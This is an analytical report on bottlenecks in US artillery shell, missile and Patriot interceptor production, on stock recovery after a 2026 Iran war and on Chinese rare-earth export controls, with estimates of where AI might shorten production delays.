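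Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general called shell bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month. They may not have been the only limit in March, when the plants made about 46,000 bodies but the Army got only 36,000 finished shells. Some of the difference may have been bodies in transit or in storage. But the filling plants were also behind schedule, and a shortage of explosive or propellant would also have kept bodies from becoming finished shells.

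Two years earlier, the main problem had looked like energetics, which are explosives, propellants and the chemicals used to make them. An Army official told Roaten in May 2024 that the time needed to start up their production was still a challenge. The Mesquite plant opened that week, and the Army expected it to supply plenty of shell bodies. After Mesquite failed, metal parts became the main constraint again, although explosives were no easier to make.

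The Army's supplier chart shows that some of the chemicals come from overseas. It lists three approved makers of TNT, the usual filling, in Poland, Australia and India, and none in the US. An American plant makes an alternative filling, IMX-104. Nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of most gun propellant, comes from France, the Czech Republic and an Army plant in Radford, Virginia. The chart lists only one supplier of nitroguanidine, another propellant ingredient, and it is in Germany. If that supplier stopped deliveries, the Army would have to qualify another or fall back on charges that don't use the chemical.

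Congressional funding was also delayed in early 2024, according to Roaten's *Shelling out*. When the Army postponed its production target in 2025, its spokesman blamed "supply chains, raw materials, et cetera," according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

The capacity to fill shells is growing faster than the supply of shell bodies. A plant in Camden, Arkansas, should eventually fill 50,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. One in Parsons, Kansas, should fill another 12,000, according to the Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. With its old plant in Iowa modernized, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, a year before it expects to have 100,000 bodies a month to fill.

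It isn't clear that 100,000 was the right target. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, finds that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements. The increase in shell production was a reaction to shortages that aid to allies had made worse, not to the total requirement for munitions. GAO warns that without such a plan the services could invest in munitions that will be in surplus.

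### Four missiles and their prewar orders

Guided missiles had worried American planners more than shells. In 2023 CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* warned that in a war over Taiwan the US would probably run out of some munitions, such as long-range precision missiles, in less than a week. The estimate came from war games, which depend on assumptions about how each side would fight, but it became one of the best-known warnings about American stockpiles.

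In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025), Bryce Loidolt, a researcher at the National Defense University in Washington, asked why production of some missiles rose after 2022 while production of others stalled. A 2024 Pentagon press release had listed large increases alongside $5.3 billion in spending on production capacity, implying that the spending had caused them, but press releases naturally leave out failures. Loidolt therefore compared four missiles with different results.

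All four are guided weapons that the US gave Ukraine before 2024, and officials or manufacturers had said they wanted faster production of each. The Army manages all of them, so differences between the military services can't explain the results. Loidolt traced purchases and production rates from 2002 to 2024 in Army budget documents, which give both the maximum rate with existing facilities and the rate with one eight-hour shift, five days a week. Loidolt then examined each program's history to find out why the results differed.

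| Missile | In use since | US orders before the invasion | Change in production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | 1981 | None for 18 years | Stalled |
| Javelin, shoulder-fired antitank missile | 1996 | Low; the line was barely active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS, guided artillery rocket | 2005 | Over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, including foreign orders | Up 40% |
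| PAC-3 MSE, Patriot interceptor | 2015 | Over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100% |

The Stinger missile's production line was cold, meaning that it had stopped and its workers, suppliers and tools had dispersed. The manufacturer had restarted it seven times for foreign customers, but they often supplied the rare old components themselves. When the Pentagon placed its own order in May 2022, several parts of the seeker were no longer on sale, and engineers had to redesign them. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Solid rocket motors were also scarce. The manufacturer at first thought that production could resume in 2023, but the estimate later slipped, and the first missiles from that order were not due until at least mid-2026.

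The Javelin production line was running, but it needed the combined orders of the Army, the other services and foreign buyers to reach the minimum rate that would sustain it. The manufacturer wanted to double output and said this might take "a couple years." It then ran short of workers, test equipment and rocket motors. By one estimate, about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers provide the materials and parts for solid rocket motors, and a delay at any one of several can hold up the whole missile. Javelin's maximum production rate fell after the invasion.

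GMLRS, a rocket with a range of about 70 kilometers, had been in steady production, and its managers had already found many of the problems that a higher rate would expose. They had bought a lifetime supply of a guidance chip, and by 2021 the manufacturer was building up a second source of rocket motors. Production still ran into motor shortages, and the Army had to update the guidance set because parts were going out of production.

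Loidolt's article gives the 2024 GMLRS rate as 14,000 a month, but this must be a yearly figure. Fourteen thousand a month would be 168,000 a year, more than six times as many rockets as the US and its partners bought in the five years to 2021. CNAS reports that Lockheed Martin built 7,500 in 2022 and said it could expand to 10,000. A 40% rise from 10,000 is 14,000, which also suggests that the increase refers to the factory's yearly capacity, not its deliveries.

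Production of the PAC-3 MSE rose most, although the missile is far more complex than a Javelin. Its manufacturer began expanding the factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before the invasion, the manufacturer planned to make 500 a year, and it reached 550 sooner than expected. The program also kept a "product road map" for replacing parts before they became unavailable.

The Pentagon moved quickly in all four of Loidolt's cases. It ordered new Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money, for example, but Stinger production stalled. Loidolt argues that fast contracts and emergency money can't explain the difference between the successes and the failures, because both groups had them. The missiles whose production rose most were the ones the military had been buying before the war. Those orders had kept suppliers working, paid for factory space and revealed problems early.

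### Other explanations for the increases

Loidolt notes that the four missiles are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable. With so few cases, other explanations also fit.

Age is one possible explanation. Among the four missiles, the newer the missile, the more its production grew. Older weapons are more likely to contain chips that nobody sells anymore and to have been built by people who have retired. But even if growth were unrelated to age, that order would arise by chance one time in 24. Age is also hard to separate from prewar orders, partly because regular orders give a manufacturer a reason to replace old parts. An old missile in continuous production, or a new one that the US had stopped buying, would make a better test.

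Emergency spending on the two missiles also differed more than Loidolt suggests. Loidolt reports $755 million in Ukraine-related investments for the PAC-3 MSE and $78 million in industrial improvements for Javelin. The two figures may not cover the same things, but a tenfold gap could explain some of the difference in production growth. The timing still supports Loidolt's argument. If PAC-3 MSE production roughly doubled to 550 a year, the prewar plan for 500 already covered about four-fifths of the increase.

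The comparison also ends in 2024, which favors prewar orders. A factory expansion that began in late 2022 could easily take more than two years to affect output, as the PAC-3 MSE expansion did. Loidolt accepts that the emergency investments may still raise output. Figures for 2026 to 2028 would be more informative, especially for Javelin, which received a three-year contract worth up to $7 billion in 2023.

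The four cases are also not independent. GMLRS, Javelin and the others all need solid rocket motors, and some share suppliers. If a motor maker prioritizes one missile, another may have to wait, so part of the growth in one program could have come from delaying another.

The 155 mm shell is a fifth case. Its design is old, but the Army never stopped buying it, and monthly output rose by about 157% between the invasion and March 2026. This suggests that age is not the whole explanation, although a shell's body has no electronics to go out of date. The increase is also evidence against a strong version of Loidolt's conclusion, because the inspector general attributes it to plant expansion and modernization, much of which the government paid for after 2022. Emergency money for lines that were already running seems to have bought more shells, whereas the $469 million for Mesquite had bought none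 by March 2026.

Regular orders seem to matter a great deal, but they probably aren't enough. Loidolt says that procurement alone won't be sufficient, and JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that wants larger stockpiles, warns that "simply placing more orders" will not overcome limits on workers, suppliers and plant capacity.

### Which delays AI could have shortened

No one seems to have published a trial of AI on any of these production lines. Estimates of how much time AI could have saved therefore have to be based on the kind of work that caused each delay, and some are little better than informed guesses.

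AI could save the least time in contracting. The Pentagon took 20 days to order the Stingers and then expected to wait about four years for delivery. If AI had written and approved the contract instantly, it would have saved a little over 1% of the total time. Emergency rules, such as permission to start work before settling the price, had already removed most of the paperwork.

Redesigning obsolete parts looks like a much more promising use of AI. Much of the work consists of understanding old drawings, finding a modern component that does the same job, changing the circuit around it and writing the test plan. AI can already do much comparable design and software work. Engineers must still test the new part in a laboratory and in flight. Public accounts of the Stinger program don't show how the four years were divided between design and testing. If, for illustration, design had taken 12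 months and AI had cut it to two, the missiles could have arrived up to 10 months earlier, but no earlier if the rocket motors had then become the critical path.

AI might have saved more time before the invasion. Program managers could have used it to monitor suppliers' notices and learn years ahead which Stinger parts would be discontinued. There is some evidence that such warnings help, since the PAC-3 MSE and GMLRS programs both planned for obsolete parts and both increased production. But buying a lifetime supply of chips in response to a warning is expensive, and parts with a limited shelf life can't be stored for decades.

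AI is also well suited to mapping suppliers. A large manufacturer usually knows its direct suppliers, but often not the firms further down the chain. A study from the 2010s, which Loidolt cites, looked at 35 important munitions and found that 98% of the critical components in the second and third tiers of their supply chains came from single or sole sources. A sole source is the only qualified supplier. With a single source, other suppliers may exist, but the manufacturer uses only one. After the invasion, the Pentagon created special teams to trace such dependencies by hand. A language model could read contracts, invoices and customs records far faster, but it would need access to them, and many belong to private companies or foreign firms.

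A map of suppliers wouldn't remove a bottleneck. In 1982, a Pentagon exercise called Proud Saber 83 tested American plans for mobilization, and the 1983 report on it concluded that a six-month surge "would yield only a negligible increase in production." The reasons it gave were long-lead parts, shortages of special equipment, and subcontractors that were the only source of the components that limited output. Officials have therefore known about the general problem for more than 40 years. AI could usefully identify exactly which fuze or chemical would run out first, but somebody would still have to pay a second supplier and qualify its product.

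AI could also look for substitutes. In early 2023 the US was short of rocket motors for GMLRS but still had hundreds of thousands of motors from an older rocket, the M26. According to CNAS, the Pentagon decided to give Ukraine a weapon that joined one of these motors to a small guided bomb, which it also had in large numbers. An AI system with good inventory data might find more such combinations, and sooner. Engineers would still have to build and test each one, and the stock of old motors would eventually run out.

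It is harder to judge how much AI could help with skilled labor. AI could turn old drawings and test records into instructions for new Stinger assemblers, and perhaps check their work through a camera, but it couldn't recover what retired workers had never written down. The new workers would also need practice with real parts, which were scarce.

New factories would probably gain less, although Mesquite may be an exception. The building opened quickly, 18 months after the contract, and the Army advertised its "high levels of automation," but it was hard to get the machines to make acceptable parts. Better simulation might have shown in advance that M107 equipment was a bad choice, or helped engineers correct it afterward. Outsiders can't tell, because the technical details are blacked out in the public version of the inspector general's report. Army officials already knew they were taking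 a risk, and another warning might not have stopped them.

The case that AI could save much time is weaker still for an explosives plant. AI could help design the plant and prepare its safety documents, but construction crews would have to build it, suppliers would have to make the special equipment, and operators would have to prove they could run it safely. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, namely Roaten's report that energetics were slow to start up and the time the Army has needed for simpler plants. CNAS found that opening new munitions lines, with the necessary tools and workers, typically takes several years. The Army did not award the $635 million contract to design and build a new artillery complex in Iowa until August 2025, as Chambers (2025) reports in *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*.

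Keeping the production lines running would have saved the most time, but better analysis might not have achieved that. The Army stopped buying Stingers for reasons that were sensible at the time: its stocks were full, it could extend the life of the missiles it had, and it was working on a replacement. Budget pressure also favored stopping. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that the services have often cut munitions to pay for ships and aircraft. To change the decision, an AI system would have had to persuade the Army to spend money every year on a missile it had enough of, in case a war caused a shortage.

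## Patriot interceptors and the 2026 Iran war

Production of the PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor, had already more than doubled by the time the US and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. American and Gulf batteries then fired Patriots far faster than the enlarged production line could replace them, even though the design already existed, as it had for the weapons sent to Ukraine.

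### How many Patriots the coalition fired

Coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriots in the first five weeks of the war, according to *Scaling Patriot Production*, an analysis for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). The count appears to come from a ledger that Payne Institute researchers compile from public reports of attacks and check with experts. FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) draws on that ledger and reports that US and Gulf batteries fired 943 Patriots in the first four days, with the Gulf states firing nearly twice as many as the US. The War Zone notes that Israel uses its own air defense systems, so US and Gulf forces presumably fired the 1,700 as well.

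Neither analysis breaks down its total by missile type, although the Patriot system uses several. The PAC-3 MSE and the older PAC-3 destroy a target by flying into it. The PAC-2 is a simpler missile, and Raytheon makes its current version, while Lockheed Martin makes the PAC-3 MSE. Some of the 1,700 interceptors were probably PAC-2s, since US allies have also bought them. FPRI compares the whole total with Lockheed's output of PAC-3 MSEs, so it probably overstates how long that production line would need to replace them.

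CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimated that US forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, out of about 2,330, in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, according to Small Wars Journal. The estimate covers only American launches of the PAC-3 and PAC-3 MSE, and leaves out up to 400 PAC-2s that may still be in US stocks. The real numbers are classified, so CSIS estimated the stock by adding up past deliveries in budget documents, then subtracting transfers to Ukraine, use in earlier campaigns and 5% for training and testing. It estimated use by combining Pentagon statements with data from Gulf countries, the forces in the region and past firing practice.

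These figures are hard to reconcile with the Payne ledger, which lists 402 Patriots fired by US forces in the first 16 days, as Cronkite News (2026) reported. To reach even CSIS's lower estimate, US forces would have had to fire another 658 in the next 23 days, or about 29 a day. That is more than their earlier average of 25 a day, even though Iran's attacks had by then fallen by 80–90% from their peak. At least one of the estimates of American use is probably very inaccurate.

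Fighting resumed in the summer. CSIS estimated that by late July the US had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of the prewar stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In August The Jerusalem Post cited a New York Times source as saying that fewer than 1,700 remained. That figure is only an upper limit and may include PAC-2s, so it is consistent with the CSIS estimate but doesn't confirm it.

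US stocks of Patriot interceptors were low before the war. FPRI reports that by July 2025, after transfers to Ukraine, they had fallen to 25% of what the Pentagon considers the minimum.

### Building one PAC-3 MSE

About 400 companies supply materials and parts for the missile, according to Defense Express' *How Long Does It Take to Produce One Interceptor Missile*. Boeing makes the seeker, a small radar, at a single plant in Huntsville, Alabama. Lockheed makes much of the other electronics itself, including the guidance processor, the radio data link, and the inertial unit that tracks the missile's own motion.

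L3Harris makes the PAC-3 MSE's solid rocket motor through its subsidiary Aerojet Rocketdyne. Workers build a case from composite material. They mix an oxidizer and a metal fuel into a rubbery binder, cast the mixture into the case and leave it to cure into a solid. Inspectors then look for cracks and gaps, because a crack exposes more propellant to the flame and can burst the motor. The motor fires in two pulses, so the missile still has thrust for maneuvering late in its flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD signs framework agreements to expand PAC-3, THAAD interceptor production capacity* ranks such motors among the most technically demanding parts of a modern missile.

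The propellant's main ingredient is the oxidizer ammonium perchlorate, which is made at only one US plant, in Utah. FPRI calls this the biggest vulnerability in the supply chain. Replacing everything the coalition fired in the first four days, including bombs and other missiles, would take about 600 tons, or 6.7% of the plant's yearly capacity, so the plant can apparently make enough for now. But a fire or accident there would stop production of every American solid rocket motor.

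L3Harris also supplies small motors that turn the missile sharply just before impact. A Polish company took seven years to start producing parts of this steering section, according to Defense Express. Finally, workers at Lockheed's factory in Camden, Arkansas, assemble the sections, test the missile and pack it in its launch canister.

FPRI gives a lead time of 24 months for the missile and 30 months for its motor. A missile can't be finished without its motor, so both figures can hold only if someone orders the motors before the missiles, as the Army does. According to Army Recognition, the Army set aside $252 million in fiscal 2024 to buy long-lead items such as seekers and motors for fiscal 2026 production. Without such early purchases, the first missile would take 30 months plus the time for final assembly.

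FPRI attributes these lead times to slow curing and to the years it takes to qualify a new supplier. Curing can't account for most of the time, because this kind of propellant normally cures in days or weeks. Qualification doesn't explain much either when the supplier is already qualified. Most of the 30 months is probably spent waiting for materials and for a place in the motor plant's schedule. CSIS reports that manufacturing lead times for munitions were historically about 24 months and rose to 36 or more when orders exceeded capacity, which supports this explanation.

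The motor therefore sets the lead time, but the seeker seems to limit the production rate. Boeing delivered roughly 650 to 700 seekers in 2025, and Lockheed delivered 620 missiles. FPRI calls the seeker the binding constraint. The small surplus of seekers casts some doubt on that, although some of the extras may have been in transit or awaiting assembly at the end of the year.

### How long replacement takes

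At 600 missiles a year, Lockheed would need 2.8 years to build 1,700. At 2,000 a year, it would need about ten months. Both figures leave out the wait for the first missile, and they are right only if no other customer takes deliveries. About half of the output actually goes to allies.

Suppose that the US had ordered 1,700 replacements on April 10, 2026, the day the Army announced an emergency production contract with Lockheed. With a 24-month lead time, the first missile would arrive in April 2028. The last would arrive on these dates:

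| Missiles built per year | If this order gets all of them | If half go to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | February 2031 | December 2033 |
| Rising steadily from 650 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030 | June 2029 | May 2030 |
| 2,000 from the first delivery | February 2029 | December 2029 |

The middle row is closest to the current plan. Even then, replacing the interceptors used in five weeks would take three to four years, and in the faster case, more than half of that time would pass before the first delivery. If nobody had ordered motors in advance, every date would be at least six months later.

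*U.S. Army advances accelerated PAC-3 MSE production through contract action* (Ames, 2026) puts the value of the actual contract at $4.7 billion. FPRI found that 94% of the money came from foreign customers, so the contract did less to rearm the United States than it appeared to. American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $4.7B More for Missiles* gives an estimated completion date of June 2030.

Nobody outside the program seems to know how long the queue for Patriot interceptors is. FPRI reports a backlog of over 4,300 for more than a dozen countries, or about seven years of output at the 2025 rate. CSIS counts only about 2,600 bought by allies since 2020, including more than 700 of the older types. FPRI's figure may include requests that have not become contracts. The order of the queue is a political decision. FPRI expects the Gulf states to wait an extra six to 12 months for replacements, behind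 American orders, even though they fired most of the Patriots used in the opening days of the war.

### The plan to triple production

On January 6, 2026, before the war, the Pentagon announced a seven-year framework agreement with Lockheed to expand PAC-3 MSE production, as Joint Forces News' *US DoW to Triple PAC-3 MSE Production* (2026) reported. A framework agreement sets out future volumes so a company can invest with some confidence, but Congress still has to provide the money each year. The target is 2,000 missiles a year by 2030, up from about 600. A similar agreement would raise capacity for THAAD, a larger interceptor that hits ballistic missiles at greater range and altitude, from 96 a year to 400.

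Building more missiles requires more seekers, and Boeing agreed with the Pentagon in April to triple seeker production over a seven-year framework, according to Boeing (2026). The company had invested over $200 million in its Huntsville plant since 2024 and raised deliveries by more than 30% in 2025. The new plan is far more ambitious than Boeing's earlier contracts, which provided for up to 750 seekers a year through 2030, according to Defense Archives' *Pentagon seeks over 300% increase in PAC-3 MSE production from Lockheed Martin*. Boeing's announcement doesn't give a year for reaching the tripled rate. If that happens only near the end of the seven years, Lockheed could have a factory ready to build 2,000 missiles in 2030 but too few seekers to build that many.

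The Pentagon is relying on both expanded production and a second supplier for motors. L3Harris broke ground in June on two plants in Arkansas that should operate by 2027 (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). Northrop Grumman signed an agreement in August to become the second source (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). Northrop already makes large solid rocket motors, but it must still prove that its motor works in the Patriot interceptor.

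The number of US companies making solid rocket motors fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017, and several newcomers are now trying to enter the market (Breaking Defense, 2026). These newcomers may end up competing for the same ingredients and parts. Demand has also been erratic. After the space shuttle program ended in 2011, yearly demand for solid propellant fell from 20 million pounds to 5 million, and companies idled plants, according to Breaking Defense's *Fixing the Achilles’ heel of air-and-missile defense with solid rocket motors*.

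Northrop argues that longer contracts would do more than anything else to raise rocket motor output, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. The company would profit from longer contracts, but events early in the war support its argument. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, by Payne Institute researchers, reported that production had not surged by mid-March because the Pentagon had placed no funded orders and companies remembered earlier promises of money that never came.

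In June the Pentagon awarded Lockheed up to $35 billion for THAAD, and in July it raised the ceiling on PAC-3 MSE work to $58.6 billion over seven years. Lockheed then awarded subcontracts to L3Harris in September, worth $4.7 billion for motors, and to Boeing in October, worth $14.7 billion for seekers (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). All of these contracts let companies start work before settling the final terms. The July award committed no money at signing, according to the U.S. Army.

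Most of the money for the next large order was also uncertain. The Pentagon asked for 3,203 PAC-3 MSEs in fiscal 2027, up from 341 the year before. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* found in August that 2,936 of them depended on a separate spending bill with unclear prospects in Congress. Without that bill, the order would shrink to 267, not far above the 225 a year that the US bought on average over the past decade.

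By the end of 2026, the program had signed contracts and started building plants, but there was little evidence yet of much higher output. In May, CSIS put production at around 650 a year. To reach 2,000 by 2030, output would have to grow by about 32% a year for four years. Boeing increased seeker output by roughly that much in 2025, but all the missile's important suppliers would have to do so every year. There is some precedent for rapid growth, as Mark Cancian, one of the CSIS analysts, told Federal News Network that Patriot production had already gone from about 150 a year to 300 and then to 600.

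Oliverio (2026), in *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, reported that the Pentagon gave contractors 21 days to propose ways to speed up production further but had not released their answers by late September. Sprenger (2026), in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*, reported that in October Lockheed was also considering production in Germany, probably with the local company Diehl. Given the Polish experience, a new foreign production line seems unlikely to contribute much before 2030.

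### When stocks recover

In May 2026, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimated when American stocks would return to their prewar levels. *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons* (Finley, 2026) gave the dates for the three weapons whose stocks would take longest to recover. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at targets on land.

| Weapon | US use before the April ceasefire | First delivery from the fiscal 2027 order | Return to prewar stock |
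|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3 and PAC-3 MSE) | 1,060–1,430 | May 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| THAAD | Up to 290 | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | More than 1,000 | March 2030 | Late 2030 |

Stocks of these weapons recover slowly because the US had ordered few of them, as with the Stinger. By contrast, CSIS expected the stock of JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, to recover within months to a year. US forces had fired over 1,100, but the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, and missiles from earlier orders were still arriving.

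CSIS based the dates on the Pentagon's delivery schedules and assumed that Congress would fund the fiscal 2027 request. It noted that about half of current Patriot production goes to the US. Moving American orders ahead of allied ones would speed recovery, and the Pentagon seems to have done this with THAAD. Budget documents generally omit delivery dates for missiles that depend on the separate spending bill, so CSIS estimated those dates from lead times and factory capacity. Since that bill was to pay for 92% of the Patriots, the Patriot date is less certain than it looks.

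The expansion could make the dates too pessimistic. CSIS also calculated a best case in which companies reach their target capacity, use all of it and deliver every missile to the US. That would require the US to cut off allies, including Ukraine, so it is better read as an upper limit than a forecast. The dates could also be too optimistic, because the estimates came out before fighting resumed. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found in July that stocks had fallen further, although Iran was launching fewer missiles than before the ceasefire.

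Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to the May estimates by saying, without giving numbers, that the military "has everything it needs" to act when and where the president chooses. CSIS agreed that the US had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, but considered even the prewar stocks too small for a war with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that replenishment would take "months and years," depending on the weapon, which is close to CSIS's view. The Pentagon's request for $95 billion for munitions in fiscal 2027, plus $21 billion in a war supplement, suggests that it wanted much larger stocks than it had.

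Even a return to prewar levels would leave the Army far short of its goal of acquiring 13,773 PAC-3 MSEs. At 2,000 a year, Lockheed would need almost seven years to build that many, even if every one went to the Army.

### Where AI could shorten the wait

No trial of AI on the Patriot line has been published, but CSIS's timeline for a typical munitions order shows where AI would have to help. The order takes about 52 months, with roughly four for funding and contracting, 36 from contract to first delivery, and another 12 to deliver the rest.

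As with the Stinger, faster paperwork would save little time. Even if AI did all the funding and contracting work instantly, the order would still take 48 months.

Scheduling looks more promising, because waiting probably takes up much of the 36 months. L3Harris's motor business also supplies THAAD, Tomahawk and the Navy's Standard missiles, so a late ingredient or a badly timed batch can affect several weapons. An AI system with access to orders and stock records from all 400 PAC-3 MSE suppliers could predict shortages and reschedule work around them. As an illustration, if half of the 36 months is waiting and better scheduling removes a third of it, the order would arrive six months sooner. But scheduling can only remove waits caused by poor coordination. If the plant has more orders than it can handle, moving one missile up the queue delays another.

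For the same reason, adding capacity may shorten lead times as well as raise the production rate. If missiles wait months because the plant is full, a second plant should shorten the wait. CSIS expects lead times to fall as the expansions take effect. AI could therefore save time indirectly by helping new factories reach full output sooner. The gain may be smaller than at the Mesquite shell plant, because Boeing and L3Harris are expanding processes they already know.

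Inspection is another good candidate for AI because checking scans of a motor for cracks is largely pattern recognition, which AI could do quickly and without tiring. The plant would still need scanners and time to scan each motor. Faster analysis would raise output only if reviewing the scans were delaying production, and public sources don't establish that it is. The Army would also want evidence that AI rarely misses dangerous flaws before relying on it, but such flaws may be too rare to provide many examples for testing.

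AI could help engineers redesign the seeker or motor so that it has fewer parts or needs less handwork. This might raise the production rate more than anything else on the list, but the new design would have to repeat tests that the existing one has already passed. A propellant that cures in half the time, for example, would have to burn correctly in heat and cold and stay stable through years of storage. Engineers can speed up aging tests with heat, but they still need real samples and test firings. Because the interceptor must hit a ballistic missile head-on, even a small change in thrust or weight could require new flight tests. A redesign begun during the war would probably have been too late for the interceptors due in 2028, but it could help with the thousands planned for the 2030s.

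The quickest gain might come from firing fewer interceptors. Crews often launch more than one at a target to improve the odds of a hit, and FPRI cites reports from Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf that batteries there fired eight at a single Iranian drone. Better software could identify targets more reliably, leave drones to cheaper weapons and recommend when one interceptor is enough. If it had reduced the coalition's use by a fifth, it would have saved 340 Patriots, or nearly seven months of production at 600 a year. The Gulf states would probably have saved more than the US, which, according to CSIS, rarely used Patriots against drones. Militaries could install the software on batteries already in the field, but commanders would want extensive tests first, because a battery that fires too few interceptors may let a missile through.

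## Rare-earth magnets and other controlled materials

Expanding the Patriot's seeker and rocket motor plants will not raise output if their suppliers run out of materials, and several of those materials come mainly from China. The best-known example is the rare-earth magnet. In many guided weapons, small electric motors turn the fins that steer the weapon, and similar motors point the seeker at its target. A missile has little room inside, so designers want the strongest permanent magnets they can get for these motors. Those magnets are alloys of rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals.

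The strongest rare-earth magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron, but they lose their magnetism more easily as they heat up, and motors inside a fast missile get hot. Ordinary grades are reliable only to about 80°C. Replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, two much scarcer rare earths, raises the limit to around 200°C. For hotter conditions, engineers usually choose samarium-cobalt magnets, which are somewhat weaker but keep working at 300°C.

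### From ore to magnet

Miners crush rare-earth ore and concentrate it. A separation plant then dissolves the concentrate in acid and mixes it with an oily liquid that takes up some rare earths slightly more readily than others. The elements are so alike that the plant may need to repeat this step hundreds of times to get a pure oxide. Another plant turns the oxide into metal with an electric current and melts the metal into an alloy. The magnet maker grinds the alloy to a fine powder, presses it in a magnetic field, bakes it solid, machines it to shape and magnetizes it.

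China dominates every stage of the rare-earth magnet supply chain, and its share is larger at later stages. The US Department of Energy's 2022 supply chain assessment put China's share in 2020 at 58% of mining, 89% of separation, 90% of metal production and 92% of magnets. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) gives similar recent figures: over 60% of mining, over 80% of processing and around 90% of high-performance magnets.

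A mine outside China is not much use to a missile manufacturer unless someone also builds the later processing stages. Until 2022, the only operating American rare-earth mine earned over 95% of its revenue by selling concentrate to a Chinese trading company, which sold it on to Chinese refiners. Dysprosium and terbium are a harder problem because they come mainly from a particular kind of clay, and China and Myanmar account for more than 99% of notable mining of it.

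### China's export controls

China restricted other metals first, requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium from August 2023 and for antimony from September 2024. Gallium goes into radar chips, germanium into infrared lenses, and antimony into infrared detectors and ammunition primers. In December 2024, China generally banned exports of all three to the US. The same notice banned sales of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

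In April 2025, China also began requiring exporters to get a license for each shipment of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium. In October 2025, it added five more elements and extended its rules to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. It soon suspended the October rules for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a wide-ranging deal between Presidents Xi and Trump. In November 2026, China extended the suspension by two months.

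| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force |
| Licenses for five more rare earths, and rules on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

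Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the suspension leaves the April licenses untouched. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, confirms that the ban on military users also remains. The truce therefore helps American carmakers and chip companies much more than weapons manufacturers. It is also very short for weapons production. A company that orders Patriot parts today, with a 24-month lead time, does not know which rules will apply when its suppliers need the magnets.

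There is little evidence that the controls have delayed weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a company making drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. Other manufacturers may have been using up their stocks, in which case a longer cutoff would do more damage.

The best-documented interruption came from American rules. In September 2022, the Pentagon stopped accepting F-35 fighters after learning that a magnet in the aircraft contained a Chinese alloy. Deliveries resumed the next month under a waiver that left the installed magnets in place. Manufacturers now face another Pentagon deadline on Chinese magnets around the new year, according to Baystreet.ca's *In 45 Days Defense Giants Must Prove Their Magnets Are China-Free*. If they can't meet it, the government will again have to choose between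 delaying weapons and granting more waivers.

### The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials

In July 2025, the Pentagon made a deal with MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. Few industrial projects have had better financial or political support, so the project's schedule gives a reasonable idea of how fast the US can build a magnet industry in peacetime.

The Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million for a stake of about 15% and to lend another $150 million for separating heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium and terbium. It also promised to buy 7,000 metric tons of magnets for military and commercial use each year for ten years. Two banks committed a further $1 billion for a new factory. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Pentagon combined new legal authority with aggressive use of existing law, including the Defense Production Act.

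The most unusual term is a price guarantee. If the market price of neodymium and praseodymium, which producers usually sell together, falls below $110 per kilogram, the Pentagon pays MP the difference. MP received an average of $51 per kilogram in 2024. In exchange, the Pentagon gets a share of the profits above a threshold.

Investors had good reason to want a guarantee, because falling prices had bankrupted the mine's previous owner in 2015, and an American cobalt mine had suspended operations when prices dropped, despite a Pentagon grant. The guarantee took effect in October 2025, and MP had received about $111 million from it by the end of June 2026. Payments fell from $51 million in the guarantee's first quarter to under $18 million in its third as market prices rose. Kannan and colleagues warn that a guarantee for one company may discourage competitors, which could leave the US with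 a new sole source.

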